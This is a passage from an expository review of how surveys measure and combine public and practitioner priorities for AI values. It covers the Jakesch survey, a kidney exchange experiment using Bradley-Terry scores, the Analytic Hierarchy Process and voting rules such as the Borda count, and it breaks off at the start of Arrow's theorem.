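Jakesch and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how much each trait raises or lowers a rating while holding the other traits constant. Their figures imply a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25. Being a practitioner lowered the rating of accountability by 0.10, transparency by 0.09, privacy by 0.08, and safety and fairness by about 0.06 each, but made no difference for autonomy. Even the largest of these drops is less than half a step. The scenario made more difference. People rated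 fairness and accountability 0.18 lower for the streaming service than for the bank.

Whether participants favored performance or fairness also depended on the scenario. Most favored performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the marketing company. The paper gives no reason, but a plausible one is that an inaccurate diagnosis can hurt any patient, while a loan rejection immediately raises the question of discrimination. Participants favored privacy over performance in all four scenarios, though by a smaller margin for the clinic than for the bank.

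Jakesch and colleagues suggest that product teams could learn about public priorities from crowdworkers, whose picks largely matched the public's. This works less well for ratings, since crowdworkers and practitioners both rated fairness 0.06 lower than the public did.

### Why the three tasks give different answers

Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public but rated it lower. These results are compatible, since someone who rates everything slightly lower can still put fairness ahead of the rest.

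Schwartz's adjustment for each person's average rating helps here, and the published regression allows a rough version of it. Practitioners' ratings differ from the public's by an average of −0.06 across the seven values, and by the same amount for fairness. Relative to their other ratings, then, practitioners placed fairness about where the public did. Autonomy stands out more, ending up 0.07 higher after the adjustment. The regression holds political views constant, and these account for part of the practitioners' preference for fairness, so the fairness gap may be somewhat larger without that control. Still, the study's best-known finding is much clearer in the picks than in the ratings.

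The top value also depends on the task. The public picked safety most often, but both the public and practitioners rated privacy highest, as Yamani and colleagues note. None of the five conflict questions sets safety against privacy, so they cannot show which of the two people would put first.

Far more of the public counted performance among the five most important values than its near tie with fairness would suggest. People may have picked it because a system that doesn't work is useless, and still be willing to give up some accuracy to treat people equally. A designer facing that conflict should rely on the third task, while the first is more useful for deciding which concerns to look into.

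Even the third task shows only which value people prefer. In one question, respondents are told that collecting less sensitive data may make predictions less accurate, but not how much less. Those who choose privacy for the clinic may be imagining anything from a handful of extra errors to hundreds. A majority for privacy therefore doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses people would accept to protect it.

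The answers also leave out people's reasons. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners who work on AI agents, criticizes the survey for recording what people prioritized but not which stakeholders or ethical frameworks they had in mind. Jakesch and colleagues themselves recommend adding interviews and focus groups, partly because groups may understand the same value differently.

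### How much group membership explains

Women rated all seven values slightly higher than men did, by 0.03 to 0.07. Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did, by 0.05 to 0.08. Liberal respondents were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness before performance. Respondents who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to do so, which surprised the researchers. These respondents did favor fairness more often when it conflicted with privacy.

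Demographic and political differences account for part of the gap between practitioners and the public. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these differences in gender and race explain about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explains about 27% of their different view of fairness. The survey provides almost no information about Black practitioners, since only three of the 140 practitioners were Black.

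A respondent's job, gender, race and politics together predict their answers poorly. R-squared, the share of the variation in answers that a regression accounts for, was between 0.07 and 0.15 for the ratings and between 0.03 and 0.08 for the conflicts. These figures include the effect of the scenario, so personal traits account for even less of the variation.

Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise. Each person rated each value once, and Jacoby's experiment showed how often people contradict themselves when they compare the same values again. Noise can also produce false findings. Jakesch and colleagues ran twelve regressions with sixteen predictors each, which makes 192 estimates. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance. Women's higher ratings are more convincing than most of the other results because they recur for every value.

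The averages can still matter despite a low R-squared. If a few thousand practitioners make choices that affect millions of people, a small difference in their priorities could add up. But the data do not support the idea of two groups with opposing values.

How practitioners were recruited is a bigger problem. People who answer a Twitter call for a survey about AI values probably care more about AI ethics than the average engineer does, which may have inflated the support for fairness. It does not easily explain the lower ratings, since such people would presumably rate ethical values higher.

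Optimism may explain the lower ratings. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate sample of AI experts. According to the news report *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts but only 17% of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. People who expect AI to go well may see less need for safeguards. Neither survey tested this, however, and the experts in Pew's study, like the public, wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

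### How the question affects the answer

The ratings are uniformly high, as ratings of ethical values usually are. The regression puts six of the seven values between 0.77 and 0.83 for a white man in the public sample judging the bank's program, before adjustments for age, education and similar factors. These six estimates are just above the fourth point on the five-point scale, and the highest and lowest differ by a quarter of a step. Only autonomy, at 0.62, is clearly lower. Best-worst scaling, which Fernholz and colleagues used, avoids uniformly high ratings.

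Order can matter too, because people may favor whatever they read first. Jakesch and colleagues shuffled the scenarios, values and conflicts, and flipped the order of the answer options for a random share of participants. They also wrote each conflict in two versions, switching which value was the goal and which might be lost. In one, treating all people equally may make predictions less accurate. In the other, making predictions accurate may mean that the system cannot treat all people equally. Assigning the versions at random keeps the wording from favoring one value overall, but the main results pool the two versions, so readers cannot see how many people the wording influenced.

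Polls about AI in general show how large such effects can be. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys with different wordings. All five used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random instead of letting them sign up. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good.

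The negative share is almost the same in both polls, while the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Many people who would choose a middle answer may lean positive when they have to pick a side. The questions also differ in substance, since a person can expect AI to do good and still feel uneasy about it. Roser concludes that wording matters but doesn't change the overall result, because negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey. For surveys of values, this suggests that the results show which side has the majority more reliably than they show its size, particularly when only one questionnaire offers "undecided".

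Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Careless or insincere answers can evidently make a rare opinion look common. The crowdworkers and practitioners in the study by Jakesch and colleagues had also opted in, so the comprehension checks are important.

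Such checks do not catch social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Few people want to tell a researcher that fairness is unimportant, and practitioners may also hesitate to contradict their employer's public position. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, collected only broad demographic information, hoping respondents would be more honest if nobody could identify them.

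### Later surveys of practitioners

Jakesch and colleagues published their results before the release of ChatGPT, and opinion has changed since. Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and by more than five to one in 2026. Roser notes that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a definition, but a change in wording is unlikely to explain such a large shift. The 2022 figures are therefore better evidence of how the three tasks work than of what Americans want today.

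In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, while more recent ones found much greater awareness. Four of the surveys, including the one by Jakesch and colleagues, compared how practitioners rank different values. Privacy came first in all four, which Deng and colleagues attribute to privacy laws. Two of the surveys place fairness and transparency relatively high, while the other two, from 2024 and 2025, place them below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility. Deng and colleagues think this is probably due to differences in context and sampling. If so, the practitioners' enthusiasm for fairness in 2022 may reflect the sample recruited through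 Twitter.

Loakman and Lin found a wider gap when they asked about a concrete practice. They surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange site. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Most practitioners (64%) and most of the public (90%) were opposed. Loakman and Lin point out that easier access to data can help practitioners' research and careers. This may be why the gap is wider than on abstract values, which people can endorse without losing anything. The samples were not random, so the percentages are rough.

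Yamani and colleagues gave the three tasks to language models from 2024. The models' answers were closer to those of practitioners than to those of the public. The eight most consistent models all chose the practitioners' top five values. Across all twelve values, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' ranking and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's. Yamani and colleagues see this similarity as a risk when engineers let models draft the requirements for new software. The models may have learned the standard list from published guidelines. When the models later had to prioritize actual requirements, they did not consistently follow the values they had endorsed.

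### Surveys outside the United States

Jakesch and colleagues expected sharper disagreement outside the Western world. Evidence is still limited, partly because later surveys used different questions. Deng and colleagues found only nine studies with practitioners in Asia. In one comparison they describe, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Both groups were talking about equality, so a list of values that uses the single word "fairness" could easily obscure the difference.

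The four-country choice experiment by Carroll and colleagues is the best direct comparison of the public. Privacy added 0.37 to a system's appeal in Australia, 0.23 in Germany and only 0.08 in China. Avoiding harm added 0.36 in Australia and 0.04 in China. Most of the Chinese figures are low, which could mean that respondents cared less about the principles or that they chose more randomly, since random choices shrink every estimate in this kind of model. But randomness alone would not change the order of the principles, and privacy counted for about twice as much as fairness in Australia but about half as much in China. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform and were almost ten years younger on average than the Americans, so nationality may not fully explain the differences.

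Carroll and colleagues also found that context matters, much as it did in the American survey. Fairness was the most valued principle for bank loans, and avoiding harm gained the most importance for medical care. This is one of the more dependable results because the two studies agree despite using different questions and samples.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, covered more countries with far fewer people. They asked whether an AI assistant should align with each of 56 values from the Schwartz survey, from "national security" to "enjoying life", in one of four scenarios (healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public-sector funding). The 112 participants lived in seven countries, including India, Germany and the United States, which works out to four people for each combination of country and scenario. If one of the four switched from strong disagreement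 to strong agreement, the group's average would move by a full point on a scale with a range of four points. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the answers may reflect social desirability bias. Their comparisons between countries are best read as a trial of the method.

Their open-ended questions are more informative. When participants wrote down which values they thought AI should uphold, fairness or avoiding bias came up 27 times and trustworthiness 19 times, but privacy and security only 7 times and accountability twice. In the American survey, over 60% of the public picked privacy and accountability from the list. The countries and scenarios differ, but the contrast suggests that a list reminds people of values they would not have brought up themselves. Many participants also wanted AI to remain subordinate to humans, which does not quite match any of the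 twelve values in the American survey. Many called values such as wealth or ambition irrelevant to a machine, which an ordinary importance scale would have recorded as a low rating.

Larger international surveys mostly ask about attitudes to AI or its regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on awareness, concern and trust in regulators in 25 countries, but does not rank values. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) come closer to ranking them in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They showed people in seven countries hypothetical regulations that favored either innovation or safety. Respondents generally preferred safety, though the strength of that preference varied by country and area of use. This is consistent with the American preference for safety, but the study compared safety with innovation rather than with autonomy or transparency.

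In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. They sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their general values, excluding their opinions of AI, and then checked how many in each profile thought AI was good for humanity. The share ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%, and most of the variation in opinion was between people with the same profile. Together with the low R-squared values in the American survey, this suggests that people who have a lot in common, including their broader values, still often disagree about AI.

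## Turning pairwise choices into weights: a kidney exchange experiment

The surveys in Germany and the United States only identified what people considered important. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built people's answers into a program that decides which patients get a kidney. In their simulations, who got a transplant depended heavily on the order in which people ranked the patients, but hardly at all on the exact weights.

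Many patients who need a kidney know someone willing to donate one, but the two are medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can swap, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. Three or four pairs can also trade in a ring. Exchanges avoid longer rings because surgeons must do all the transplants at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best combination of swaps in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc. The American weights have reflected, among other things, which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ.

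### Which attributes may count

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 crowdworkers to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four patient attributes that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and set aside anything that American policy already covered, such as medical compatibility. They then dropped every category that more people wanted to exclude than include.

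| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behavior (diet, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three, because mentions fell sharply after general health.

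Letting participants supply the attributes avoids the limits of a ready-made list. But open questions only measure what comes to mind, and people may endorse attributes they don't think to mention. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps 30 of the 100 participants would have accepted criminal record as a relevant attribute if asked directly. Their instructions also gave age as an example, which probably inflated the number of people who mentioned it.

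Dependents may have been left out for this reason. Those who mentioned them favored counting them by 18 to 5, but most people didn't mention them. A follow-up question about each category would have shown whether the rest opposed counting it or just hadn't thought of it.

The procedure also lets the majority decide which attributes are legitimate. Ten responses named age as something that ought not to count, but the experiment still ranked patients by age. Most participants did not find race acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions. This stops the algorithm from using race directly, though the researchers warn that subtler forms of bias could remain. An attribute more common in one group than another could still lead the algorithm to treat the groups somewhat differently.

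### Eight patients in 28 pairs

Freedman and colleagues gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before the diagnosis had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These combine into eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs.

A new group of 289 crowdworkers judged all 28 pairs of patient profiles in random order, making 8,092 choices in total. For each pair, they chose which patient should receive a single kidney. Half of the participants saw the two profiles in reversed positions, to balance out any effect of position.

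Participants could not declare a tie, and each person judged each pair only once. Later kidney surveys repeated questions to measure how often people change their answers.

### From choices to scores

The simplest summary is how often each profile won. Freedman and colleagues wanted a number for each profile that could go into an algorithm, so they used the Bradley-Terry model.

The idea behind it goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In 1927, he imagined that each item has a true strength, which people perceive with some random error, and that a person comparing items picks whichever seems stronger at that moment (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Jacoby's study of political values rests on the same idea.

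Thurstone assumed the errors follow a bell curve. A slightly different curve leads to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the two models usually give very similar results. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Hamilton and colleagues also give a derivation that needs no error curve. It assumes that odds multiply. If people choose a over b by 2 to 1, and b over c by 3 to 1, they should choose a over c by 6 to 1. Now pick any item as a reference and let p_i be the odds that item i beats it. The odds that i beats j are then p_i × 1/p_j, or p_i/p_j. Since odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, this gives

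P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The odds are 63/37 = 1.70 for a over b and 58/42 = 1.38 for b over c. If the odds multiplied exactly, a would beat c by 1.70 × 1.38 = 2.35 to 1, but the actual odds are 72/28 = 2.57 to 1.

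The model therefore cannot match all three results exactly. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set at 1.00, which leaves two scores to fit three results. The scores that make the observed choices most likely are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

| Comparison | Actual wins per 100 | Predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63 | 1.00 / 1.57 = 64% |
| a over c | 72 | 1.00 / 1.40 = 71% |
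| b over c | 58 | 0.57 / 0.97 = 59% |

Each prediction is off by about one point, but the errors cancel out for each patient. Patient a won 135 comparisons, and the predictions for a also add up to 135. The totals always match because the model's estimates depend only on each item's total number of wins, given which pairs people judged. When every pair comes up equally often, as in the kidney survey, the Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks the profiles in the same order as their number of wins and adds only the distances between them.

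### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that a single scale explains all the choices. If most people prefer a to b and b to c, the model requires a majority for a over c that is at least as large as either of the other two. In real data, most people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and no set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain this limitation by comparing the number of probabilities with the number of free parameters. Eight profiles have 28 winning probabilities, one for each pair, but the model has only seven free parameters to fit them.

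The model also assumes that the answers are independent once the scores are known. They can't be fully independent here, because each person gave 28 of them. Sixteen of the pairs set a 30-year-old against a 70-year-old, so a respondent who always favors the young contributes 16 choices that reflect one opinion. The scores are therefore less certain than they would be with 8,092 independent choices.

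The basic model can also give the same result whether respondents disagree or are uncertain. Suppose half the respondents care only about age and the other half only about drinking. A young heavy drinker and an old light drinker would then each win half the time, as if everyone had tossed a coin. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that estimate separate scores for several hidden groups, but these are hard to analyze. The same confusion of disagreement with uncertainty arises in training language models from human feedback, where developers often use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn raters' choices between two responses into a reward.

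### What a score four times higher means

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
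| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most. Four pairs of profiles differ only in age, and across them, being 70 divides the score by about 11 on average. Heavy drinking divides it by about 8 and past skin cancer by about 3.5. Freedman and colleagues note that this puts behavior ahead of general health, as in the first survey, but that other examples of each might have come out differently. (They also estimated scores from the three attributes alone. The published column for these seems to have three pairs of rows swapped, so readers should ignore its opposite order for drinking and cancer.)

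The top score is a little over four times the second. According to the formula, 1/(1 + 0.236), or about 81%, of respondents would give the kidney to the patient with no history of cancer. The ratio does not mean that they consider this patient's life four times as valuable.

Suppose two patients are identical except that one would recover from surgery a week sooner. If 99 out of 100 people chose the one who recovers sooner, that patient's score would be 99 times the other's, even if everyone agreed that a week's difference is trivial. The ratio shows only how lopsided the choices are. If people hold strong views but split evenly, the ratio is 1.

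This matters when an algorithm adds scores together. Four young light drinkers who have had skin cancer have a combined score of 4 × 0.236 = 0.944. An algorithm that maximized the total score would save one otherwise identical patient who had never had skin cancer instead of all four. The researchers never asked anyone about such a choice, because every question involved one kidney and two patients.

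### Using the scores to break ties

Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two other patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with only one of the others, so one type B patient will not get a kidney. A standard algorithm chooses between the two type B patients arbitrarily, while the modified one chooses the patient with the higher score. If one solution helps three patients and another helps two, the modified algorithm chooses the first, whatever the scores.

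The researchers tested this on a simulated exchange that resembled the American one where data allowed. Every day some pairs joined the pool, others left, and the algorithm proposed matches. The simulation made half of these matches fail, because real matches often fail for last-minute medical or logistical reasons. The researchers ran each algorithm through 20 five-year simulations.

Both algorithms matched about 62% of all pairs. Without the scores, this rate was about the same for all eight profiles, but with them, patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Ties are evidently common enough for a tie-breaking rule to greatly affect who gets a match.

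Nearly all of the effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Both algorithms matched other pairs at roughly the same high rate. Respondents made a general judgment about age, drinking and health, but it mainly affected patients already disadvantaged by blood type. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this counts for or against prioritizing patients.

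The researchers then kept the profiles in the same order but made their scores almost equal, from 1 for the top profile and 0.999 for the second down to 0.993 for the last. The results barely changed, and other weights with the same order also made little difference.

This result was not guaranteed, because the size of the weights can matter even in a tie. Suppose one solution saves a patient from the top profile and one from the bottom, while another saves two from the second profile. The original scores favor the first solution, by 1.003 to 0.472. The nearly equal ones favor the second, by 1.998 to 1.993. Presumably such cases were too rare to affect the totals, or they canceled out. The finding is encouraging for designers who have only a ranking, but it applies only to tie-breaking in this kind of pool. The size of the weights would matter far more if they could override the number of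 transplants.

### How far the experiment goes

Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the general population, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real system would also need to cover more than two ages. The researchers want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights.

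Another concern is that the questions described a waiting list, while the algorithm runs an exchange. Unlike a patient on a waiting list, a patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney goes to someone else. Respondents might think this gives such a patient a stronger claim, regardless of the patient's age.

The scores also don't show why people made their choices. Some may have favored the 30-year-old because a younger patient would probably live longer with the kidney, and others because they thought a 70-year-old had already had a fair share of life. Seeing a medical forecast for each patient might change the first group's choices but wouldn't change the second's. Similarly, a respondent might mark down a heavy drinker out of blame or out of concern that the new kidney would fail.

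Freedman and colleagues present their method as a compromise between two ways to build moral judgment into machines. One is to program in an ethical theory, but philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and most theories are too vague to implement. The other is to let a system learn from examples of human judgments, but then people may be unable to explain its decisions or notice when it has learned a prejudice. In the kidney study, people first decide which attributes are relevant, and the system learns from choices that involve only those. The resulting system is easy to inspect, but it ignores everything else about a patient, including dependents, even though people said in 18 responses that dependents should count.

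### Asking how many times more important

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the distances between items from how often people prefer one to another. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people judge those distances directly. Thomas Saaty developed AHP at the University of Pennsylvania in the early 1970s and set out the mathematics in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977).

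Respondents say which of two items is more important and how many times more, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. If safety gets a 3 against privacy, privacy automatically gets 1/3 against safety.

The "hierarchy" comes from repeating this at several levels. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) describes how the method helped the author's teenage son choose a college. Comparing four criteria gave ambience a weight of 0.49, reputation 0.24, academics 0.21 and location 0.05. The next step compared five colleges on each criterion. Multiplying each college's score on a criterion by that criterion's weight, then adding the results, gave Northwestern 0.387 and Swarthmore 0.270. Swarthmore scored higher on reputation and academics, but Northwestern's lead on ambience outweighed this.

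Suppose a respondent judges safety 3 times as important as privacy, privacy 2 times as important as transparency, and safety 4 times as important as transparency. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since the first two imply that safety is 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as transparency.

| | Safety | Privacy | Transparency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Privacy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
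| Transparency | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.14 |

With three items, we calculate the weights by multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root, which gives 2.289, 0.874 and 0.500. Dividing each by their sum, 3.663, gives weights of about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. Under these weights, safety is 2.6 times as important as privacy and 4.6 times as important as transparency, and privacy is 1.7 times as important as transparency. Each ratio differs from the respondent's answer by about the same proportion.

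Thomas Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector. If the answers are perfectly consistent, each number in the safety row is the weight of safety divided by the weight of the item in that column. Multiplying each number by that item's weight gives the weight of safety each time, so the three products add up to exactly 3 times the weight of safety. The other rows work the same way. If the answers are inconsistent, no set of weights gives a multiple of exactly 3 in every row, but one set always gives the same multiple in every row. Here that multiple is 3.018. For three items, these weights are the same as those from the cube roots.

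The excess over 3 measures the inconsistency. Dividing it by the number of items minus one gives 0.018/2, or about 0.009. To judge whether this is large, Saaty divided it by the average for tables of random answers, which is 0.58 for three items. The resulting consistency ratio is about 0.016 in this example. If the ratio is much above 0.10, respondents should reconsider their answers.

A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. Thomas Saaty warned that improving consistency doesn't bring the answer closer to the truth. The Saatys also didn't want people to eliminate inconsistency, because someone who can never contradict an earlier answer can't learn anything new. They advised comparing fewer than ten items at a time, which would rule out a single table for the twelve values in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues.

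AHP has an advantage over the Bradley-Terry model here because it lets respondents say that one patient's claim is only slightly stronger than another's. Some evidence suggests that people can make such judgments. In the study of causes of death that Gregory and colleagues describe, people gave almost the same ratios whichever dollar standard they started from.

Ng, Cheung and colleagues reported a larger test in *Eliciting Health State Preferences With Analytical Hierarchy Process* (November 2025). They had 504 Hong Kong residents compare five aspects of health in pairs on the 1–9 scale and rate each level of each aspect from 0 to 100. The combined results were then used to judge which of two health states was better, and they matched Hong Kong's standard health values in 92.9% of 196 pairs. This supports using AHP to rank options, although many of the pairs may have been easy. It does not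 show that AHP correctly measures how much better one option is than another.

### Objections to the method

The most serious objection, made by Dyer (1990) in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, is that AHP's rankings are arbitrary. Dyer focused on the assumption that people can weight the criteria without considering the options being ranked. But "safety is three times as important as privacy" doesn't specify how much safety or how much privacy. A respondent might be comparing a few prevented deaths with a leaked email address, or a few bruises with leaked medical records.

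One symptom is rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing options. R. W. Saaty gives the example of an investor who considers high return and low risk equally important and compares two investments, here called X and Y. A third investment, Z, then becomes available, while the investor's opinions of X and Y stay the same.

| Options compared | Investment | Return | Low risk | Overall |
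|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | X | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| | Y | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Three | X | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| | Y | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | Z | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

X ranks first initially, but Y ranks first once Z is added, because the numbers in each column are shares of a total. Z has an excellent return and accounts for 60% of that column, which shrinks X's lead over Y there from 0.50 to 0.20. Z accounts for very little of the low-risk column, so Y's lead there hardly shrinks. Adding Z therefore makes the investor switch from X to Y, even though Z itself ranks second.

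R. W. Saaty accepts this result and recommends using the new ranking. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, also defend relative measurement, in which the value of an option depends on what else is available. This view has some merit, since an investor can learn from a new option what kind of return is possible and reassess the old options. But in the example, the investor's judgments of X and Y did not change, and it is hard to see why the choice between them should.

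A better reply is that AHP has a second mode in which reversals cannot happen. People rate each option against fixed standards, such as "excellent" or "average", instead of against the other options. R. W. Saaty recommends this for college admissions, where a school sets its criteria independently of who applies that year. The same reasoning seems to apply to most decisions an AI system would make about people. For example, whether one loan applicant ranks above another should not depend on who else applied that day. But someone has to set the standards, and a new kind of decision may not have any yet.

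This is less of a concern for researchers who only want to weight a list of values, without scoring any options. If a respondent answers consistently and judges every value by the same question, such as how important it is for an AI system, adding another value does not change the order of the rest.

Other objections concern inconsistent answers, which may produce weights that contradict an answer the respondent gave directly. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, study sets of weights that are "efficient", meaning that no other set fits every answer at least as well and some answer better. In one of their examples with four items, the second item is twice as important as the third in the direct comparison, but efficient weights can make it anything from four times to a quarter as important. The consistency ratio in this example is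 only slightly above the usual limit of 0.10.

Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick proposed a stricter test, which *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (2024) describes. The weights should preserve both the order of the items and the order of the gaps between them. If someone says that safety beats transparency by more than it beats privacy, the gap in weight between safety and transparency should be larger than the gap between safety and privacy. The weights in the three-value example above pass this test, but the eigenvector method doesn't guarantee that weights will.

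*On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) proves that raising a judgment in favor of an item can sometimes make the eigenvector method rank it below another item that it had matched or beaten. This never happens with the simpler method of multiplying the entries in each row and taking the root. R. W. Saaty had advised against the simpler method for important decisions because it can produce a different order from the eigenvector. That is true for larger tables, but it is not obvious that the eigenvector's order is more trustworthy. A researcher who gets two different orders from the same answers would do better to report that the respondent's judgments do not determine the order.

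## Combining many people's priorities into one ranking: two European datasets

Suppose a company asks people to rank three values for its hiring software and gets these answers:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Safety | Privacy | Fairness |
| 33% | Privacy | Fairness | Safety |
| 32% | Fairness | Safety | Privacy |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. 67% prefer safety to privacy, 68% prefer privacy to fairness, and 65% prefer fairness to safety. Whichever value the company puts first, about two thirds of the people would prefer one particular alternative. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. It can arise without anyone making an error, unlike the circular answers that some of Jacoby's respondents gave.

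The Borda count, which dates from the same period, still gives a ranking in this case. A value earns one point each time a person ranks it above another value, so with three values, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Per 100 people, safety gets 35 × 2 + 32 = 102 points, privacy 101 and fairness 97.

Each value's points equal the number of pairwise comparisons it would win, so the Borda count gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model when every pair comes up equally often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result back to Zermelo. In the example, the model's scores are almost equal and imply that about 52% of people would choose safety over fairness, but only 35% would.

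According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favors options that most people find acceptable over options with strong support and strong opposition. That seems sensible for a group that has to live with one policy, though critics complain that it favors bland options. The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head majority votes each option wins. Here each value wins one, so all three tie. Some AI developers reduce raters' answers to a majority vote on each pair before they fit the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to switching from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, although the model's formula stays the same.

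### How the list of options affects the result

If the company drops privacy from the list, fairness beats safety by 65 to 35 and moves from last place to first. Dropping fairness leaves safety on top, and dropping safety leaves privacy on top. The company could therefore put any of the three values first by removing one of the others, without anyone changing their mind.

Adding a value can have the same effect. Suppose the company adds "equal treatment", which people consider almost the same as fairness. Everyone ranks the two next to each other, and half of each group puts fairness higher. Privacy now gets 169 points, fairness and equal treatment 147 each, and safety 137. Safety drops from first to last because most people now rank two versions of fairness above it instead of one. Privacy gains because most people rank it above both versions.

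This matters in practice for anyone who splits a principle into several statements, as Fernholz and colleagues did with transparency. It also affects language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many close neighbors. Using it requires defining "close", which for a list of values means deciding whether transparency and explainability are one value or two.

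### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that such problems are not specific to one voting rule. In its usual modern form, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
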